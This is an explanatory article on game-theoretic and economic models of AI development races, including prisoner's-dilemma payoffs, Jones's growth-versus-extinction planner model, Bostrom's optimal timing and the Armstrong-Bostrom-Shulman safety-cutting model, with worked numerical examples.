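# How much AI rivals deploy in a race that endangers everyone: equilibrium models

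## The race to deploy AI as a game

In an AI race, companies or states compete to develop and deploy advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Moving faster brings a competitor income, growth or power. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including the competitors, such as the loss of human control over AI systems. Economists and game theorists model this situation to work out how fast the competitors will go, how far that is from the speed that would be best for all of them, and what would change it.

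The models build on an older economic literature on research races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace that literature to work from around 1980 on how market structure affects the pace of research and development. A firm in those races could lose only the prize and the money it had spent. The AI models add a hazard that the research itself creates and all competitors share.

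### Players, choices and payoffs

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A player's payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes by how much the player wants them, and they need not be amounts of money.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a small example in which two agents, A and B, each either race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or hold back. AGI means systems at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

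| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A's best response is to race in both cases, and so is B's, because B faces the same payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

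Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. The players can end up with 2 each without malice or confusion, even though both know that mutual restraint would give them 3. A promise to restrain does not solve the problem by itself, because a player who breaks it gets 4 instead of 3. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described the position of AI laboratories as "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an interview with Gilson (2026). He imagines each laboratory reasoning that whatever is going to happen will happen even if it slows down, so it may as well be in the race. This reasoning depends on the laboratory's belief that its own restraint would barely reduce the danger.

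Small changes to the payoffs produce different games. The first three rows below are the successive tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the last two are further variations on them. Each row gives one player's payoffs, and the last column excludes randomised strategies.

| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Both race |
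| Mutual racing more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Winning worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race; both restrain |
| Winning worth less still | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both race; both restrain |
| Mutual racing worse than defeat | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | One races, the other restrains |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think a race raises several catastrophic risks at once. Mutual racing remains the equilibrium, though it leaves both players worse off than before, because a player who holds back while the other races still gets 0. Next they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the first developer of AGI would gain lasting dominance. The lead might have to be very large, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. With this change, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and they conclude that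 racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In the third row racing never does worse than restraint, and it does better whenever the rival races, so a player with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. For a proper coordination game, in which each player's best response is to match the other, racing alone has to pay less than joint restraint, as in the fourth row. Then trust decides the outcome. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability p. Restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should restrain if p is above one half. If racing alone paid 2.5, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure of B. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach meaning only to the order of their numbers, while these thresholds depend on the sizes, so they illustrate the logic and estimate nothing.)

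The fifth row is the game of chicken. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, and if extinction is likely enough when both players race, the best response to a rival who races is to stay out. Each player would then want to be the first to commit to racing.

Comparing the table's rows is an exercise in comparative statics, the study of how an equilibrium changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. Most results about AI races take this form. Scholars disagree about which row is closest to the real race.

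In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice while its rival's choice stays fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating the rival's choice as fixed in an AI race, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and a state that races may convince its rival that it has no alternative. Writing in 2025, they saw no race to AGI under way yet, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and talent still moved between laboratories and countries. They worried that talk of a race could start one.

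By the autumn of 2026, insiders were describing an AI race already under way. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", and argued that slowing down would take coordination across the industry and then across the world. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, giving the government's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Within weeks, company leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Bessent's remark describes a best response to a rival that races, but it leaves open whether the United States should pause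 if China did, as it should in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What "AI use" stands for

Real competitors have more than two options, so most models replace the choice between racing and restraint with a quantity, here called AI use and written a. It measures how fast or how heavily an actor develops and deploys AI. Higher AI use brings more growth and more risk. An actor's best response is then a rule that gives its best level of AI use for each level the rival might choose. In equilibrium, each actor's AI use is a best response to the other's.

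In a made-up example, each of two companies chooses its AI use by the rule a = 2 + half of its rival's AI use. The only equilibrium is 4 and 4. If some new caution lowers the 2 to 1, each company would cut its AI use by 1 if its rival's stayed the same. But each also reacts to the other's cut, so the new equilibrium is 2 and 2, and the total effect is twice the direct one. If each company instead eases off when its rival speeds up, because so much danger has already built up, the rule might be a = 6 − half of the rival's AI use. The equilibrium is again 4 and 4, but lowering the 6 to 5 reduces it only to about 3.3, because each company cuts less when the other cuts too. Much of the disagreement between models arises from whether they assume that a company uses more or less AI when its rival uses more.

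AI use can stand for how quickly companies, ministries or armies hand work over to AI systems. It can also stand for the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes into research on the next model instead of serving customers or testing for safety, or for the precautions left out. In the static models that Fudenberg and Koh survey, developers decide once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. In their own model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds.

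Speed and missing precautions can be treated as the same thing, partly because faster development leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for half as long before the next replaces it, so safety researchers have half the time to study it or work with it. An actor can therefore reduce its safety margin by speeding up, even if it still runs every planned test.

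Still, a single number for AI use leaves out important distinctions. A country could put existing models into every hospital and tax office while holding back research on stronger ones, and it would get much of the growth with less of the new danger. Low AI use also need not mean halting development. Amodei's "pacing" would let training go on while companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they do.

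The players may be companies or states. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that maximise profit, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider governments acting in the national interest. This difference affects the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and the two note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses. A government presumably counts its citizens' lives, and may also fear domination by a rival in a way that a company does not.

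### Two externalities

An externality is an effect of one actor's choice on others, such as smoke from a factory, so the actor has no reason of its own to take it into account. The AI race has two externalities, and they push in the same direction.

The first is the risk externality, the danger that one company's speed creates for others. Suppose one more unit of AI use earns a company 3 and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost that company and a second company 200 each. The first company expects to lose 2 from the added risk, so it gains 1 overall and goes ahead, which leaves the second company 2 worse off. If both go ahead, the chance of disaster rises by two points. Each then earns 3 but expects to lose 4, so both are 1 worse off than if neither had gone ahead. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the example includes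 no prize or rivalry. Counting the losses of people outside the race would widen the gap between each company's interest and the common interest.

The second externality arises because a company that speeds up reduces its rivals' chances of winning the prize. Suppose two equal companies each have a 50 per cent chance. If one speeds up, its chance rises to 60 per cent and the other's falls to 40. If the other then speeds up too, both return to 50 per cent, but the danger is greater. This externality also exists in harmless industries, wherever one firm's success is another's loss.

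Fudenberg and Koh put both into one model. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β:

profit of firm i = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for instance, a firm that advances one unit alone raises its profit by 35 per cent and cuts its rival's by almost 10 per cent. If both advance one unit, both profits rise by 22 per cent. Separately, once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Only the leader's capability affects this risk, so a firm that advances while behind takes profit from the leader but adds no danger until it overtakes.

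### How the race differs from a build-up of weapons

In a classic arms race, the danger to a state comes from its rival's weapons, while its own, accidents aside, are there to protect it. Such races can spiral because of the security dilemma, which the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* describes as other nations mistaking one nation's defensive measures for aggression. If a state could be certain that its rival had disarmed, it would be out of most of its danger, whatever weapons it kept.

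An AI developer's own system might escape control even if its rival shut every laboratory tomorrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that racing endangers the likely winner too, and that the danger can outlast the race, since a first AGI might behave well and a more powerful successor might not. An extra missile helps its owner apart from the money it costs, whereas an extra unit of AI use makes its owner both more likely to win and more likely to perish, so the best response has to balance the two. Holding back therefore reduces the danger to an actor even when its rival refuses to follow. Jones's imagined laboratory judges that reduction to be almost nothing.

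Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat of retaliation, but in an AI race the danger of the technology itself can deter a follower without any threat. The follower may prefer losing to the added risk of overtaking the leader.

The two kinds of race are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help one state find another's missiles and submarines, which would weaken nuclear deterrence, and that a state about to fall behind might bomb its rival's data centres. To that extent an AI race includes an arms race, and a rival's systems are also dangerous in the way its weapons are.

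### Five quantities

The form of the game depends on how many competitors there are and whether they can observe and respond to one another over time. Within each form, the models vary five quantities that determine the payoffs.

- Danger per unit (σ) is the rate at which each unit of AI use lowers the survival probability (S), the chance that no existential catastrophe happens. In the two-by-two table, a higher σ lowers every payoff in which somebody races.
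- Growth per unit (g) is the rate at which each unit of AI use raises consumption.
- Enmity (e) measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for an actor, from 0, as good as its own, to 1, as bad as disaster. The 0 for restraining alone in the first table implies a good deal of it, or a loser who gets very little.
- The loser's shortfall (b) is the fraction of the winner's consumption that the loser goes without. Two actors without any ill will towards each other can still race hard if b is large.
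- The lead (Δ) is the leader's head start in capability, which the follower must make up with extra AI use or fewer precautions. With a lead the table is no longer symmetric, and the same danger can weigh quite differently on the two players.

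## How much AI a single decision-maker would use

To measure how far a race departs from the best outcome, economists first work out how much AI a "planner" would use, meaning a single decision-maker who controls all development and chooses for the good of everyone. The planner has no rivals, so it only has to weigh growth against danger. The usual starting point is a model by Charles Jones, the economist who described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. He first set out the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and the published version is Jones (2024).

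### The stopping rule

Set consumption per person today at 1. If the planner chooses AI use a, consumption and the survival probability become

c = e^(ga)  and  S = e^(−σa)

(Jones writes T for a and δ for σ, and treats T as the number of years the AI runs.) All the growth and danger arrive at once. Either the world ends, or everyone consumes c forever. The planner maximises S × u(c), where the utility u(c) measures how good a year of life is at consumption c, and being dead counts as 0.

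One more unit of AI use raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also brings a probability σ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should go on until the two are equal, σu(c) = g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to

v(c) = g/σ,  where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put the rest of a 40-year-old's life, perhaps 40 years, at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today.

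The simplest case is log utility, u(c) = ū + ln c, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The constant ū is the utility of today's consumption. With this function c × u′(c) equals 1, so v(c) is ū + ga, and the rule becomes

a* = 1/σ − ū/g

Jones takes g = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and ū = 6, which gives 100 − 60 = 40 units of AI use. This planner would accept about a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a roughly 55-fold rise in consumption. The first unit raises consumption by 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent risk of losing a life worth 6 years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. People's lives become more valuable as they grow richer, and by the fortieth unit the expected loss has risen to 10 per cent, equal to the gain.

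The gamble raises the planner's expected utility only from 6 to 6.7. Stopping at 20 units would bring it to 6.55, with a 7-fold rise in consumption and an 18 per cent risk, so a planner unsure of its figures would lose little by stopping early.

The answer is also very sensitive to those figures. If σ is 0.02, g/σ is 5. That is less than the 6 that a year of life is worth, so the planner should use no AI. Halving g has the same effect. Jones calls his two values for the danger "completely made up", and 10 per cent growth is generous, since it is five times the American average of the past 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he argues that tasks which still need people will delay the large gains. He also argues that misuse of AI against one weak link, such as the financial system, could do great harm much sooner, and both effects would lower g/σ.

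### Risk aversion and wealth

Log utility has no upper limit, so enough consumption can make up for almost any risk. Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. Log utility is the case γ = 1. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and today's value of life, it is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and would reach only 7 with infinite consumption. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57 per cent. Jones's results for σ = 0.01 are:

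| Risk aversion (γ) | AI use | Consumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones finds the implications of γ at or below 1 unappealing, because such a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar view in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a model of AI takeover. With realistic risk aversion, their planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI unless the planner can eliminate the risk of extinction. This result holds unless utility is unbounded.

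The same formula explains why richer people should accept less risk. Take a country with a tenth of American consumption and the same log utility. A year of life there is worth 6 − 2.3, or 3.7, years of local consumption. At σ = 0.02, where the American planner would use no AI, this country's planner would use 13 units and accept a 23 per cent risk. No single level of AI use suits both countries, yet the catastrophe would strike both. Tolerance for risk also depends on taste. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate risk better than the average person, and so take gambles that others would refuse.

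### When AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, the planner only chooses whether or not to use AI. Using it permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but carries a one-time risk that everyone dies. In a more extreme version, consumption becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers the case where AI cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk at which the planner should still use AI.

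| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a risk-averse planner, longer life matters far more than unlimited wealth. Extra consumption adds little as utility nears its ceiling, whereas a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a chance of dying from AI. Simple arithmetic explains most of the effect. Jones discounts the future at an effective 1 per cent a year, and mortality of 1 per cent brings the total to 2 per cent, so a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving mortality raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A three-quarters chance of 67 years is worth about 50, so the planner would accept a risk of about 25 per cent of dying from AI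 for the medical gains alone.

These cutoffs assume that the medical gains require the dangerous AI. If narrower systems could deliver most of those gains, the planner should compare the risk with the much lower cutoffs in the columns that exclude longer life.

### Paying to reduce the danger

So far the planner has taken σ as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

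The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little. The calculations above give no weight to future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best share in the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

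The percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation. He values removing all of the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the utility of a single year's consumption. If the full cost is counted, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best share is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Heavy spending can therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is closer to the researchers' estimates than to the baseline.

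### Bostrom's case for accepting high risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about existential risk, takes the argument from longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

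In his first calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or when x is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

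The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on valuing distant years as much as the next one. Bostrom also considers discounting future years at 3 per cent a year, which makes the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33. The limit then falls to 44 per cent.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but some people would die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But an average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year and so missing a launch with an 80 per cent chance of success, which lowers their chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The best delay without discounting is therefore short, about 8 months in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, it is 9.4 years. Bostrom expects safety research to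 be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

All this assumes that only people now alive count. Extinction then takes a few decades of life from each of them, and the lives of people who might have been born later don't count. Bostrom says he adopts this view for the sake of analysis. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

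In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds that disclaimer inadequate for a paper that policymakers may take literally. He objects that people care about future generations and would not trade a high chance of everyone's death for a very long life of their own. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom concedes part of the point about preferences, writing that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for a moderate aversion to such gambles lengthens his best delays without changing their general pattern, but his calculation still leaves out future generations.

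### Future generations and rivals

Jones's stopping rule counts future generations, but they don't change the answer. His planner adds up utility over an endless future, and population size and the discount rate multiply the benefits and losses equally, so they cancel. They cancel because consumption in the simple model never grows without AI. If it would grow anyway, later generations would be well off without the gamble and would have more to lose from it. In the yes-or-no model with γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight instead raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too.

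Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the stopping problem by letting the economy grow at 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. In one case this shortens the optimal period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another it leads the planner not to use the AI at all.

Even when Jones's model includes future people, its figure of 6 for the value of a year of life comes from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. The planner in the model therefore treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would think extinction worse, which would justify more caution.

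The planner also decides everyone's AI use, whereas a company or state in a race can stop only its own. Jones writes that the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities", and his July 2025 slides list competition and race dynamics among the open questions. Once a second actor shares the danger, v(c) = g/σ no longer determines when either actor should stop, so the race version of the model uses each actor's best response to the other instead.

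## How concern about the rival and the winner's share set the level of precaution

A planner stops when further growth is no longer worth the danger. A competitor has another reason to accept danger, because its own caution may let a rival win. This reason is stronger the worse the rival's victory would be compared with its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small model of this choice.

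### Capability minus safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). AI use here means the precautions a team leaves out, 1 − s. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner deploys its AI, so the losers' precautions don't affect the danger.

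A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its two options are therefore worth

overtaking: just under s − Δ

losing: (1 − e) × s

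The follower gives up if losing is worth at least as much as overtaking, which is the case when es is no greater than Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it picks the highest safety level at which the follower gives up:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing would also give it 0.2, half of the leader's safety level. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower would have overtaken, because its payoff would have been almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from losing.

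The shared danger deters the follower from taking risks, which allows the leader to be careful. The less the follower minds losing, the more careful the leader can be, and once the lead is as large as the enmity e, the leader can take full precautions. Two teams that are level take none, unless e is 0. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, describes similar restraint. When the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

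### What the teams know

Real teams may know less than this. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ means that capability matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a reckless weak team can beat a careful strong one if μ is 0.5, but recklessness rarely changes the result if μ is 10.

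Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut brings an expected gain of εes/μ. It also brings an expected loss of ε/n, because with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway and now wins less safely. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

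If each team knows only its own capability, x, stronger teams take more care because they are more likely to win anyway. Suppose there are two teams and the rival sets its safety at a fixed multiple k of its capability, so that its score is (1 − k) times its capability. Cutting safety by ε then lets a team beat rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). Beating such a rival is worth e × kx. The expected loss from the cut is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, x/μ. The expected gain equals the expected loss when ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, k = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)).

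When every team's capability is public, the top team's safety is Δ/e. If μ is small enough that no team reaches total safety, averaging over the possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Its own capability | x/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))) |
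| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when the teams know nothing. When each team knows its own capability, the winner's capability averages one third. Dividing that by 1.5 gives an average safety of 0.22 and a risk of 78 per cent. When everything is public, the average lead is one sixth, average safety is one third, and the risk is 67 per cent. The next table compares this case with three others and uses the fuller formulas where some teams reach total safety.

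| μ | Enmity (e) | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk rises with enmity between teams and falls as capability becomes more important. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team without this information cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a strong reason to cut.

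Public information is more dangerous than private information once μ is large enough. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means that every team must be weak. With public information, the winner takes large risks if the top two teams are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. For two teams with e = 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous at a μ of about 1.7.

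In the private-information case with μ = 0.5, even enmity just above zero leaves a risk of 67 per cent, although teams with no enmity at all could all choose total safety. The weakest teams hardly ever win, so they lose almost nothing by cutting safety. Slightly stronger teams must then cut theirs to stay ahead, which puts the same pressure on teams stronger still. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, but judging by their formulas, trust would help much less if the teams kept their progress secret from each other.

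They also suggest merging teams, since extra teams usually raise the risk in their model, though other models of competitor numbers disagree.

### Where enmity comes from

The single number e combines two sources of enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology would greatly increase the winner's power. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over the next fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

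A little algebra separates the two sources. Let the winner receive a share w of the gains and the loser the rest, and let each side give a weight α to the other's outcome. A weight of 0 is indifference, a positive weight is goodwill, and a negative weight is hostility. Then

value of winning = w + α(1 − w)

value of losing = (1 − w) + αw

Winning beats losing by (1 − α)(2w − 1). Dividing this by the value of winning gives enmity on the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use:

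e = (1 − α)(2w − 1) / (w + α(1 − w))

The table uses a winner's share of 0.8. The last column shows the disaster risk for two teams with public information and μ = 0.5.

| Weight on the other side (α) | Value of winning | Value of losing | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.3 | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 78% |
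| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.29 | 0.3 | 83% |

The middle row contains no ill will at all. When α is 0, e is simply the loser's shortfall, here 75 per cent.

In the first row, each side cares half as much about the other's outcome as about its own. Losing is then worth two-thirds as much as winning, so a follower would not accept much extra danger to avoid it. Dividing the prize more equally can have the same effect. If the winner took 60 per cent and neither side cared about the other, e would again be 0.33. Later proposals to share the gains follow this logic. If the two sides were as hostile as in the last row, a 60–40 split would lower e to 0.75, the same as for indifferent rivals with an 80–20 split.

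In the last row, a rival's victory is worse than disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out of their model, but it is easy to add. The follower would drop every precaution sooner than lose, so the shared danger no longer deters it at all. The leader can then stay ahead only if its own safety is no higher than its lead, 0.3. (The formula Δ/e would give 0.23, but the leader does not have to go that low, because the follower has no more precautions to drop.)

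This calculation uses shares of utility. If a fifth of the gains from AI would already make the loser very rich, the loser's share of utility may be well above a fifth, which would make e lower.

Enmity also depends on how bad an actor thinks the disaster is. Emery-Xu and colleagues let this vary between states, reasoning that democracies take more care than autocracies to avoid casualties. In their model, a state that minds disaster less takes fewer precautions, and a more careful rival responds by reducing its own precautions.

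### Payoffs that depend on relative capability

Some writers assume that states care about their position relative to a rival. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe two competing economies, each of which tries to maximise

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. They assume that alignment work slows the growth of capability, and they conclude that both economies will cut alignment to the minimum viable level. Their reason for leaving safety out of the payoff is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment is a future one.

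That omission is enough to produce the result. More capability always raises an economy's payoff, so each economy would cut alignment to the minimum even if ψ were 0. Rivalry affects only how much each loses from the other's choice. If ψ is below 1, both economies get higher payoffs when both race than when both hold back, so the payoffs as written are not those of a prisoner's dilemma.

Including the harm from a disaster changes this result. Suppose the winner ends with a capability of 1 and the loser with 0. If each side's payoff is 1 for winning, −ψ for losing and −D for a disaster, enmity is (1 + ψ)/(1 + D). With ψ = 1, enmity is at its maximum of 1 when D = 1, but only 0.2 when D = 9. In the second case, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose total safety. Concern with relative power removes all caution only from states that consider disaster no worse than defeat.

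### When a small lead does not decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. The LessWrong essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), written partly with Nuño Sempere, identifies this assumption as a main cause of the race to the bottom. A team that is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly, and this large gain always outweighs the tiny increase in risk.

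The essay replaces this cliff with a chance of winning that rises smoothly. In the notation used here, a small shift from safety to speed pays only if

(% fall in own safety) / (% rise in own chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e) × (rival's safety / own safety)

When the two sides are equally careful, the right-hand side equals e, the level of enmity, so a 1 per cent relative rise in the chance of winning is worth a cut in safety of up to e per cent. At e = 0.75, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative rise of 2 per cent, is worth a cut in safety of up to 1.5 per cent, for example from 0.80 to 0.788. The right-hand side is smaller if the rival is more careful. At e = 0.5, it is zero when the rival is twice as safe, and no cut in safety is worthwhile.

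Emery-Xu and colleagues build the smooth version into a full model of two states. The chance that one state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (own score − rival's score)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10, and 99 per cent when m is 50. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the limit in which m is infinite.

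When two states know they are equally capable, a small safety cut ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. The gain is worth es × mε/4 and the loss is ε/2, so equilibrium safety is 2/(me). At e = 0.5, safety is 0.08 when m is 50, 0.4 when m is 10, and total when m is 4 or less. In the original model, the two states would have taken no precautions.

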